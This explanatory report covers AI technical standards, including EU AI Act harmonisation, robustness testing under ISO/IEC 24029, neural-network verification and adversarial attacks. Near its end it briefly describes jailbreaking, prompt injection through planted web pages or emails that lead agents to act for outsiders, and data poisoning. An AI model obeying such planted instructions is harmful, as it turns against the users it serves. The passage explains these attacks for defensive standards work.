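# Technical standards for AI robustness, interpretability, data-centre security and hardware security: what to specify and how to measure it

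## What a technical standard does, and who is writing them for AI

A technical standard is a published document in which a recognised body or group sets requirements, test methods or vocabulary. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Standards have long existed for plugs, bolts and hospital equipment, and governments now want them for artificial intelligence, particularly for four properties. Robustness is how well a system maintains its required behaviour when its inputs or conditions change, whether by chance or because of an attacker. Interpretability is how well people can work out, from a model's internals or outputs, why it behaves as it does. Data-centre security protects the buildings and networks that hold the model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model and are all someone needs to copy to have the model. Hardware security provides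 the same protection at the level of the chips.

Standards do different jobs. A vocabulary standard defines terms, as ISO/IEC 22989 does for AI. A management standard sets out how an organisation should run its affairs, including who accepts a risk, who reviews it and which records exist. ISO/IEC 42001 is the best-known management standard for AI. A test-method standard specifies how a laboratory should measure something, without setting a pass mark. The ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks is of this type. A performance standard adds the pass mark. An interface standard fixes the form in which separate systems exchange information. ISO/IEC 25870, a draft on the data elements of AI incident reports, is close to an interface standard.

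Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July 2026 data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists all of these titles. None of the major titles on the sheet is plainly a performance standard, so a certificate is not necessarily proof that a system performs well. A company can earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while its model fails on slightly blurred photographs, because the certificate covers the company's procedures.

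In a standard, the verb determines whether a provision is binding. Under the international standards bodies' drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. European drafters follow the same convention. When they copied the AI Act's definition of an AI system into a draft on logging, they changed "may" to "can" and added a note explaining why. Some documents contain no "shall" at all. For example, StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes one planned European report, which will explain how the AI standards fit together, as purely informative, with neither requirements nor guidance.

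### A requirement that someone can test

"The system shall be robust" has the right verb and is still useless. Two honest laboratories could test the same product against it and reach opposite verdicts. To agree, they need seven things in writing: the object under test, the property, the conditions (or, where someone is attacking, the threat model), the metric, the procedure, the threshold, and the evidence to keep. Here is the same sentence rewritten for an imaginary model that screens airport baggage, with invented figures:

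> (1) Release 4.2 of the screening model, with the image-processing software shipped with it, (2) shall keep flagging bags that contain a prohibited article (3) when random sensor noise with a standard deviation of 5% of the grey scale affects the X-ray image. (4) The measures are the number of misses (bags with a prohibited article that the model does not flag) and the number of false alarms (harmless bags that it flags). (5) A tester who did not build the model shall draw 2,000 images of each kind of bag at random from a collection the developer has never seen, add the noise with a recorded random seed, and run each image once. (6) The model passes with at most 83 misses and at most 200 false alarms. (7) The tester shall keep the images, the seed, the software version and every output for five years.

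Each part of the clause prevents a model from passing when it shouldn't. If the clause did not specify the release, the developer could test one version and sell another. If it counted only misses, a model that flagged every bag would get a perfect score.

The limit of 83 misses allows for chance in a sample of 2,000 images. Suppose the buyer wants a true detection rate of at least 95%. If the test allowed 100 misses, or 5% of the sample, a model whose true rate was exactly 95% would pass about half the time. With the limit at 83, that model passes less than one time in twenty. But a model slightly better than 95% will sometimes fail, so the drafter has to decide which error is worse.

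For deliberate attack, the third part must include a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they can reach, what resources they have and what they want. A result means little without one. For a data centre, the object is a site with its staff and suppliers, and the evidence comes from inspection as much as from measurement. For interpretability, the second and fourth parts, the property and the metric, are the hardest to specify, because being correct and helping the reader are separate properties of an explanation, and each needs its own metric. Where a drafter cannot specify the metric or the threshold, the clause can only require the developer to document what they did and found, and an assessor to check that the record exists and is complete.

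Real drafts are specific about some things and loose about others. iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* reproduces the opening pages of prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard on logging. Its object is the AI system, the property is the technical capability to record events automatically, and the logs are evidence. The threshold is left to the provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, which decides how much traceability is appropriate using a table of hazards. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep logs until people can identify and attribute the harm. Two providers with similar products could apply this rule in good faith and choose different retention periods. An assessor can check their reasoning but has no required figure to compare the periods with.

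### Where the demand comes from

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, calls for a research programme on interpretability, robustness and control (keeping a system within limits that its operators set). It also calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, with the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to lead the work, and recommends exploring location checks on advanced chips. The White House wanted breakthroughs in interpretability and robustness rather than standards, which suggests that it thought the science was not ready to standardise.

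The EU set legal requirements for AI before the science behind them was settled. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their life. High-risk systems include those used for hiring and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. Article 13 requires providers to make a system's operation transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. This is a weaker requirement than interpretability in the research sense, because deployers must be able to understand what a score means but nobody has to explain the model's internals.

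Neither article contains a numerical requirement. In European product law, legislators usually set the goal and leave the technical detail to standards.

### How a voluntary document gains legal force

Article 40 of the Act links its general requirements to detailed technical standards. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard, and they draft it, put it out for comment and publish it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether the text is compatible with the Act and, if satisfied, has the reference published in the *Official Journal of the European Union*. The document then becomes a harmonised standard that carries a presumption of conformity. According to the Commission's standardisation request, this means authorities are to presume that a high-risk system that follows the standard meets the requirements of Articles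 9 to 15, as far as the standard covers them.

The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses. Each harmonised standard has an annex, usually called Annex ZA, that maps its clauses to articles of the law. A provider who followed a cited logging standard would gain a presumption of conformity on logging but not on robustness. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider who proves compliance another way must build the argument from scratch and persuade the authorities of it. Few companies will choose that if a standard exists, so a voluntary standard can end up defining what the law requires in practice. If the standards bodies fail to deliver, Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt common specifications, which carry the same presumption.

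EN 18286, which covers quality management systems, is the only standard so far to have gained legal force under the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates the approval to June 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, records formal adoption on 12 July and publication of the Commission's decision in the *Official Journal* on 14 October. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard covers defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system in organisations that provide AI systems. It therefore concerns how a provider organises its work, and a provider cannot use it to show that a given model withstands noise or attack.

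### The bodies

International AI standards are written by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a subcommittee of the joint technical committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The subcommittee had published 44 standards and was developing 48 more as of July 2026, according to Portail Qualité.

The European counterpart is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) of CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees. It dates from 2021, and by the same count it had published 18 documents and had 35 in development. The two committees' work overlaps by design. JTC 21 adopts international texts where they suit European law and writes its own where they don't, because SC 42 has no duty to follow the AI Act. JTC 21's logging draft, for example, relies on an SC 42 document about AI system logs.

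ETSI, the third European standards organisation, began in telecommunications and has a committee on securing AI. According to an earlier Portail Qualité sheet, from 2024, the committee was working on a specification for AI computing platforms, which is closer to hardware than most of JTC 21's work.

The United States has no equivalent of the presumption. NIST publishes guidance, such as Special Publication 800-239 (discussed under data-centre security), that becomes binding when a contract or an agency rule refers to it. Finding all the documents from NIST's AI centre requires searching for three names. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, as NIST (2025) announced to its staff and advisers. It has appeared in documents as CAISSI since October 2026, and its web page now has the full name as its heading, *Center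 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

The likely cause is an order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the order made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* quotes the instruction to the executive branch to use "SI" in place of "AI" as far as the law permits. An "SI system" in a recent NIST document is therefore an ordinary AI system, and the term implies nothing about its abilities. The centre's tasks have hardly changed. Its new page repeats whole items from the Commerce Department's earlier list with only the term changed, and its duties include helping industry develop voluntary standards.

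ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had passed on a report that three senior officials would move there. NIST is still issuing some guidance under the centre's new name, and has announced a set of practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. But a drafter who plans to rely on the centre's test results should have a second source in mind.

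### Where the drafts stand

Europe's standards are late, and the delay has led to a change in the law. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. Each draft would then go to the Enquiry, the stage at which national members vote and comment. If the result was positive, the associations would skip the second ballot, the Formal Vote. Comments from the Enquiry would wait for the next edition. The associations aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

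The law firm CMS reported that several members of the committee objected, warning that the shortcut could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Earlier, in January 2025, a complainant had pressed the Commission on the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and on the range of experts in JTC 21, according to the European Ombudsman. The associations answer that every draft still passes through the working groups and an open Enquiry. That is true, but if an objection raised in the Enquiry is deferred to the next edition, it doesn't help a company governed by the first edition in the meantime.

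Legislators also moved the deadline. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists the delayed standards in its recitals among the reasons why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The deadline for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the new deadline for AI in products that already have their own safety laws is 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

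Robustness has fared worst. Until recently, Part 2 of the AI trustworthiness framework was to cover both accuracy and robustness, but StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now gives its title as "Transparency". The German standards institute, DIN, opened two new projects on 4 August 2026, and its *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5. The registers give no reason for the change, but the new numbering matches the order of the Commission's request, which StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* gives as logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. DIN still lists Part 2 under "Accuracy and robustness", although the abstract below is about transparency, so a contract that cites prEN 18229-2 for robustness refers to the wrong document.

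Two other drafts, the logging part and prEN 18228, went to Enquiry in May 2026, the month given on the cover page of prEN 18228 (CEN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, deals with deliberate attacks on high-risk systems. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, it is to contain objective criteria for deciding whether a defence is adequate, which would make it closer to a performance standard than anything else on the European list. Internationally, ISO lists the enquiry ballot as closed for the third part of the neural-network series, which covers statistical methods. Registers lag behind the committees' work, so each stage below is given with the date of its record.

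| Document | Subject | Latest recorded stage | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989:2022 | AI concepts and terminology | Published | Portail Qualité, July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | AI management system | Published | Portail Qualité, July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 | Explainability and interpretability, objectives and approaches | Published | Portail Qualité, July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Robustness of neural networks, statistical methods | Draft, enquiry ballot closed | ISO, June 2026 |
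| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Testing of AI | In development | Portail Qualité, July 2026 |
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management system | Cited in the *Official Journal* | Digital Policy Alert, October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry | CEN, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry; publication planned for 30 May 2027 | iTeh Standards, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft, German edition dated January 2027 | DIN |
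| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development | Portail Qualité, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project begun | DIN, August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project begun | DIN, August 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of AI systems | In development | Portail Qualité, July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment framework | In development | Portail Qualité, July 2026 |

None of the titles here concerns chip design or the physical security of data centres. A drafter working on either has to draw on general security standards and American work.

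Providers may well face Article 15 in December 2027, when the first high-risk duties begin, with no harmonised standard for robustness. They would then have to choose their own tests and defend them. EN 18286 took about a year to go from Enquiry, which CEN and CENELEC announced in autumn 2025, to citation in October 2026. At that pace, a robustness standard would have to enter Enquiry around December 2026, four months after the project opened, to be in force in time. That looks doubtful, because the logging part, which iTeh Standards lists as due at Enquiry in February 2025, arrived more than fifteen months late. The drafters of Part 5 may have older text to build on, which would help. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has written a non-binding robustness guide for the interim, but the guide still directs readers to prEN 18229-2.

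## Measuring robustness to noise and small input changes

Until Europe has a robustness standard, a provider that has to choose its own tests can use the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind most image, speech and sensor systems. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), sets out six steps. The tester states the goals and metrics, plans the tests, runs them, analyses the results, interprets them, and decides whether the system has met the goals. If it hasn't, the tester goes back to whichever step was at fault. The tester may change the metrics at this point, so a standard that adopts this workflow should also require the tester to keep the failed result.

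Part 1 sorts the methods into three families. Statistical methods measure performance on samples, formal methods prove a property mathematically, and empirical methods rely on field trials and expert judgement. Part 2, published in 2023, covers formal methods. The ballot on part 3, a draft covering statistical methods, closed on 28 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's register.

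### The operating conditions and the permitted change

A test result is meaningful only for a stated set of inputs, which the series calls the domain. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), gives the example of a face detector. Its domain might require faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels with more than 70% of the face visible, seen by a camera no more than 30 degrees above or 20 degrees below straight on. Anyone can check whether a photograph meets these requirements.

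Part 3 of ISO/IEC's draft *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) requires the organisation to state whether a test concerns rare conditions inside the domain or conditions outside it. For a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany, a cheap microphone is inside the domain and an Austrian speaker is outside it. A different mix of inputs can also change overall performance, even if no single recording is unusual, as when the developer assumed equal numbers of men and women but 80% of the callers are men.

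The tester then has to specify what the system should do when the input changes. Under a stability requirement, the output must stay the same. Under a sensitivity requirement, it may vary within a set range. Under a reachability requirement, a system that acts over time must never enter certain states, however its inputs vary. A clause should define these terms itself, because part 2's definition of sensitivity contradicts the note beneath it. Under the definition, a network is more sensitive the more its output varies, but the note describes a more sensitive network as less likely to change its output.

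A robustness test needs to specify the type and size of the permitted change. For random noise, these are the distribution and its spread. For worst-case changes, researchers usually limit either the L-infinity distance between the altered input and the original, which is the largest change to any single value, or the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, so each colour value can change by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The usual L2 limit for the same photographs is 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

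A model that passes under one of these limits may fail under the other, because they allow different changes. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 colour values. Changing all of them by 8/255 stays within the L-infinity limit but gives an L2 distance of about 1.7, far over the L2 limit. Changing one of them by half its range stays within the L2 limit but exceeds the L-infinity limit.

The size of the input change has a large effect on accuracy. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tested one type of network at four noise magnitudes, and the network's accuracy under attack ranged from 46.95% to 11.48%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers under attack, adds a note to entries whose developers limited the change to 0.031 instead of 8/255 (0.0314).

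### Proving that no permitted change alters the answer

In a formal method, the tester writes the network as an exact mathematical model, writes the requirement as a mathematical statement, and runs a tool that searches for a proof. The tool returns a proof, a counterexample (a permitted input for which the network fails the requirement), or no conclusion.

A network with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Let x1 and x2 each be 0.5, and allow each to move by up to e in either direction. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The network computes

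> h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
> h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)
> y = h2 − h1

and its answer is correct if y is above 0. The simplest proof method, interval bounds, carries the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity through the network. At e = 0.1 both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h1 lies between 0 and 0.2. By the same arithmetic h2 lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The lowest conceivable y is the lowest h2 minus the highest h1, or 0.1, and the highest is 0.7. Every permitted input gives a y above 0, which is a proof.

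At e = 0.15 the same steps put y between −0.1 and 0.8, so the method reaches no conclusion, although y never actually falls below 0.2. The bounds are too loose because they combine the lowest h2, which needs both inputs at 0.35, with the highest h1, which needs x1 at 0.65, and no input can meet both conditions. At e = 0.3 the network does fail, because the input (0.8, 0.2) gives h1 = 0.6, h2 = 0.5 and y = −0.1. Interval bounds can prove this network safe only up to e = 0.125, half its actual safe range.

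Better tools close much of the gap by splitting the problem into cases. For e = 0.15, one case covers the inputs where x1 is at least as large as x2, and the other covers the rest. In the first case, h1 is x1 − x2, so y simplifies to 2 × x2 − 0.5, which is at least 0.2. In the second, h1 is zero and y is x1 + x2 − 0.5, which is also at least 0.2. This settles the question for e = 0.15, which the intervals could not do. But each additional ReLU can double the number of cases, and real networks have thousands of ReLUs.

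Researchers compare such tools in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest one, in which thirteen tools worked on 3,373 problems in the main track, with a time limit on each. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This rate is not a reliable guide to the rate on a product, because many of the networks are small. They range from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, the size of one image classifier. The two vision transformers (a modern design for image models) have at most 76,000 parameters, because the team that proposed them shrank them to make verification feasible, and the permitted change is only 1/255.

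Results for six image classifiers are a better guide to ordinary use. Their developer trained them specifically so that their robustness could be proved, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. In the table, certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the tool proved safe. The last column also counts the images on which the tool timed out, as if they were all safe.

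| Data and permitted change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Certified accuracy plus timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
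| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

In the first two rows, the standard network looks almost six points more robust, but if most of the images that timed out are safe, the wide network is more robust. A technical standard that ranks products by certified accuracy therefore has to fix the tool and the time limit, or a faster computer can change the ranking. The timeouts alone used about 35 days of machine time.

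Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues count results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The competition's winner had one such result, fourth-placed NeuralSAT had 94, and an early prototype had 955. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months mostly by instructing an AI coding tool, had none listed. Reputation is a poor guide to a verifier's reliability, so a laboratory should first run its verifier on problems with known answers. The competition includes 100 small networks built for this, half of them safe and half unsafe, and another set with counterexamples that are hard for common attacks to find.

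Anyone can check a counterexample by feeding it to the network. Claims of safety are harder to check, and the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that an independent program can confirm. Because computers store numbers to limited precision, an input on the edge of failure can fail in one software library and pass in another. The organisers now judge every counterexample in one fixed version of the software. A standard should require this too, along with a new test when the developer moves the network to a chip that uses lower-precision numbers.

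### Estimating robustness from samples

Nobody can write an exact formula for fog, and proofs are infeasible for many large networks. The alternative is to test a sample of inputs, which can estimate how often a network fails but can't, without further argument, show that no failure exists. In the two-input network at e = 0.3, for example, about 9% of the permitted inputs give a wrong answer, and ten random trials would miss all of them about 40% of the time.

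Part 3 has two main tests. The performance-drop test measures accuracy under normal and disturbed conditions and compares the difference with a threshold. The failure-rate test applies one change to each input and counts how often the output breaks a rule. For example, a tester might swap neighbouring letters in a sentence and check that the verdict stays the same. This needs no correct labels, because the tester compares the system's outputs before and after the change. The tester must set the threshold for each test beforehand and justify it.

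A robustness requirement needs a minimum accuracy under the disturbed conditions as well as a maximum performance drop. Under ISO/IEC's draft, a system is robust if its drop is below the threshold. Judged by the drop alone, a classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 90% does worse than one whose accuracy falls from 60% to 58%, and a classifier that gives the same answer to every input shows no drop.

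The draft also lists measures based on a network's confidence, and treats low entropy, meaning confident predictions, as a sign of robustness. But a network can be confident and wrong, so these measures should not determine whether it passes, though they might help a developer find weak spots.

For images, the disturbances usually come from a corruption benchmark, a fixed set of degraded pictures. The best known, ImageNet-C (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), applies 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog and heavy compression, at five strengths each. Developers often quote the average accuracy, which can hide a serious failure on one kind of corruption. For example, a classifier with 80% accuracy on 14 kinds and 10% on fog still averages about 75%.

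Robustness to one kind of change is also a poor guide to robustness to another. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports two vision models with similar scores for random perturbations (7.4 and 8.0) but very different scores for geometric masks laid over the picture (81.9 and 4.1). The ISO/IEC draft sensibly requires testers to assess each disturbance separately where possible, and then meaningful combinations. Combinations matter because a camera that copes with darkness and with rain separately may fail when both occur together.

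Randomised smoothing gets a guarantee out of sampling. The system adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and outputs the most common answer. Moving the original input a little moves the cloud of noisy copies only a little, so the vote can shift only by a limited amount. If the winning class has a probability of at least p under the noise, no change with an L2 distance below R can alter the vote:

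> R = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The tester can't know p exactly, so the formula uses a lower confidence bound on p, calculated from the samples.

This makes the certified radius depend on how many samples the tester takes. Suppose s is 0.5, the confidence is 99.9%, and the model gets every noisy copy right. With 100 samples, the lower bound on p is about 0.933 and R is about 0.75. With 1,000 samples, the bound rises to about 0.993 and R to 1.23, and with 10,000 samples R is about 1.60. If a standard requires a radius of 1.0 but doesn't fix the sample size, the same model could pass or fail depending on how many samples the tester takes. Wrong answers also reduce the radius. Ten in 1,000 samples lower it to about 0.99.

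The guarantee applies only to the network's vote over many runs. If a developer certifies the vote but sells the network without it, because a thousand runs per picture are too slow, the certificate doesn't cover the product. The confidence level applies to each picture separately, so up to ten wrong certificates among 10,000 pictures certified at 99.9% would not be surprising.

### Testing by attack

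Attacking the network takes less computation than other ways of looking for worst-case changes. Most attacks use the gradient to find the direction in which a small change to each input value would hurt the answer most. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) takes one step in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and moves the input back into the permitted range whenever a step takes it outside. A successful attack has found a real failure, but an unsuccessful one may have been too weak to find a failure that exists.

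A developer can make gradient attacks fail without making the network safer. Suppose the two-input network outputs 1 whenever y is above 0 and 0 otherwise, instead of outputting y itself. Its decisions stay the same, but its output is now flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. At e = 0.3 the attack stays at (0.5, 0.5) and finds no error, although (0.8, 0.2) still gives the wrong answer. Researchers call this a masked gradient. It can also arise by accident. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites work that found it in TRADES, a respected training method, under certain settings.

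AutoAttack, the usual remedy, is a fixed suite of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, one looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and one, Square Attack, uses no gradients. *Auto-ART* recounts that when AutoAttack's developers re-tested more than 50 defended models, they found that earlier tests had overstated robustness, often by more than ten percentage points. The 2020 edition of RobustBench, which uses AutoAttack, lists four published defences whose accuracy was between 89% and 94% on unaltered inputs but below 2% under attack.

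AutoAttack does not evaluate every defence reliably. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because these defences often only hinder gradient attacks. The project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms makes an exception for defences with provable guarantees, such as randomised smoothing (Cohen and colleagues, 2019). The maintainers also welcome adaptive attacks, which an expert designs against one particular defence, but consider them too slow to standardise.

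The most informative test, in which an assessor who knows the defence tries to break it, is also the one that two laboratories are least likely to perform identically, so it is hard to specify in a standard. A workable clause would require AutoAttack as a minimum, followed by a fixed number of days of this testing.

ISO/IEC's draft requires much less. Its two-sentence clause on adversarial robustness proposes measuring the misclassification rate at a fixed maximum change. It lists FGSM, PGD and interpretability techniques as possible ways to produce the change, ending with "etc", so a developer could choose the weakest. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests its networks with attacks that include FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack. The accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network ranges from 48.10% to 60.44% depending on the attack, so the choice of attack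 would determine whether it met a 55% pass mark.

### Reporting the result

A proof gives a lower bound on a network's worst-case accuracy, an attack gives an upper bound, and a good report includes both. Suppose, with invented figures, that a network correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 test images. An attack succeeds on 250 of those, a verifier proves 520 safe, and 130 remain undecided. Worst-case accuracy on this set is then between 52% and 65%. If the pass mark is 60%, these results don't show whether the network passes, so the standard has to say in advance how to count undecided images. Counting them as failures seems reasonable for a safety component. For a product where errors do little harm, that rule would mostly favour networks small enough to verify.

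The report should also give the domain, the permitted change and its size, the ordinary accuracy, every attack with its settings, the verifier's version and time limit, and the number format the network used. The result is no longer valid when conditions change. Under draft part 3, the organisation must regularly collect data from actual use and repeat the assessment against the same thresholds, at intervals that depend on the risk.

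### Making a network more robust, and the price

Adversarial training is the standard way to improve accuracy under attack. In each round, the developer searches for the permitted change to each example that most increases the network's error, usually with PGD, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered examples. Ten steps of PGD add ten passes through the network for each weight update, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation.

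Training methods that use less compute can fail abruptly. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* compares ten-step PGD training with N-FGSM, a single-step method, on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. At the first of the four noise magnitudes, N-FGSM reaches 22.68% accuracy under AutoAttack and PGD training reaches 23.78%. At the last, N-FGSM falls to 0.00%, while PGD training still reaches 4.13%. A developer who tested only at the first magnitude would miss this failure.

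Adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy. In RobustBench's 2020 table, a network design called WideResNet-28-10 reached 94.78% ordinary accuracy with normal training and 0.00% under attack. The best adversarially trained version of the same design reached 89.48% ordinary accuracy and 62.76% under attack. It lost about five points on clean photographs and still misclassified more than a third of the photographs under attack.

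Larger networks and more data have since reduced the loss. *Initial Query*, on the researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces a later version of the table, in which the leading network has 93.27% ordinary accuracy and 71.07% under attack. Its developers used 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. Newer entries have probably scored higher.

Comparing a robust model with a weak ordinary model understates the accuracy lost to robustness. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares the accuracy of the 98 CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench tested at 8/255 with that of ordinary models. It cautions that public leaderboards mix many architectures, so a gap between a robust model and the leaderboard doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. A developer who claims that robustness lowered accuracy by only one point should have to report the accuracy of the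 same network trained with and without adversarial training.

Training for provable robustness lowers ordinary accuracy further. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the certifiably trained networks in the table above reach about 57% ordinary accuracy and about 35% certified accuracy. They are different, smaller networks, so certified training explains only part of the gap to 93%. Even so, few buyers would accept a classifier that gets about four in ten photographs wrong in order to have a robustness proof for about a third of them.

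### Whether small changes are the right ones to test

Engineers who run vision systems often object that their systems fail because of dirt on the lens, a new supplier's packaging or a road sign from another country, not because someone changed every pixel by 8/255. There is evidence for this in the verification competition, where one team trained a small traffic-sign network on German signs. It reached 96.45% accuracy on German signs but, counting only the classes the countries share, 88.17% on Belgian signs and 81.50% on Chinese signs. Accuracy fell without any attacker, because of a change in the inputs that a pixel limit can't describe.

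The objection is right about most field failures, and a drafter should start from the disturbances that actually occur in the domain. Small-change tests are still worthwhile where someone can alter the digital file before the network reads it, as with an uploaded photograph or a suspect program scanned by a malware detector. In the baggage example, the smuggler packs the bag but doesn't alter the X-ray image, so a test that limits pixel changes would cover the wrong attack.

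Formal methods are beginning to cover realistic changes. One set of competition problems involves moving a camera in a room, but only by around a hundredth of a millimetre. In another, a second network generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit and feeds them to the classifier, and the two networks are verified together. A proof then covers every slant the generator can produce, but checking whether real handwriting stays within that range requires data.

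Robustness is easier to prove for small networks that read sensors. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark from Collins Aerospace on estimating the remaining life of aircraft components, in which between 2 and 16 inputs may be off by 5% to 40%. A maintenance engineer would recognise errors of that size. The field's classic benchmark uses collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, which have five inputs, and their specified properties cover whole ranges of flight situations. A standard could reasonably require proofs for systems like these today. For a large camera-based network, it can require corruption tests, a strong attack suite and continuing measurement in use.

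Robustness is harder to measure for text because no small numerical step turns one sentence into another with the same meaning. The competition's language problems use paraphrases instead. A language model converts each version of a sentence into 30 numbers, the tester defines a box containing these numbers for all the versions, and the verifier checks that a small classifier with 128 hidden units gives the same classification throughout the box. People attack the language model, which this proof does not cover.

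## Measuring robustness of language models and agents to deliberate attack

A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text, so anyone who can give it text can try to give it instructions. In jailbreaking, a user tries to get output that the developer has forbidden, such as help with building a weapon. In prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that the model will read while it works for someone else. Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them send mail, change files or spend money. In data poisoning, which usually starts earlier, an attacker alters the data a model learns from or the documents it will later look up.

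NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage of the system's life cycle when they happen. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) uses the 2025 edition to class jailbreaking as a "misuse violation" (NISTAML.018). A contract that cites the taxonomy should name the edition, because ETSI's baseline security standard of December 2025 still lists the 2023 edition.

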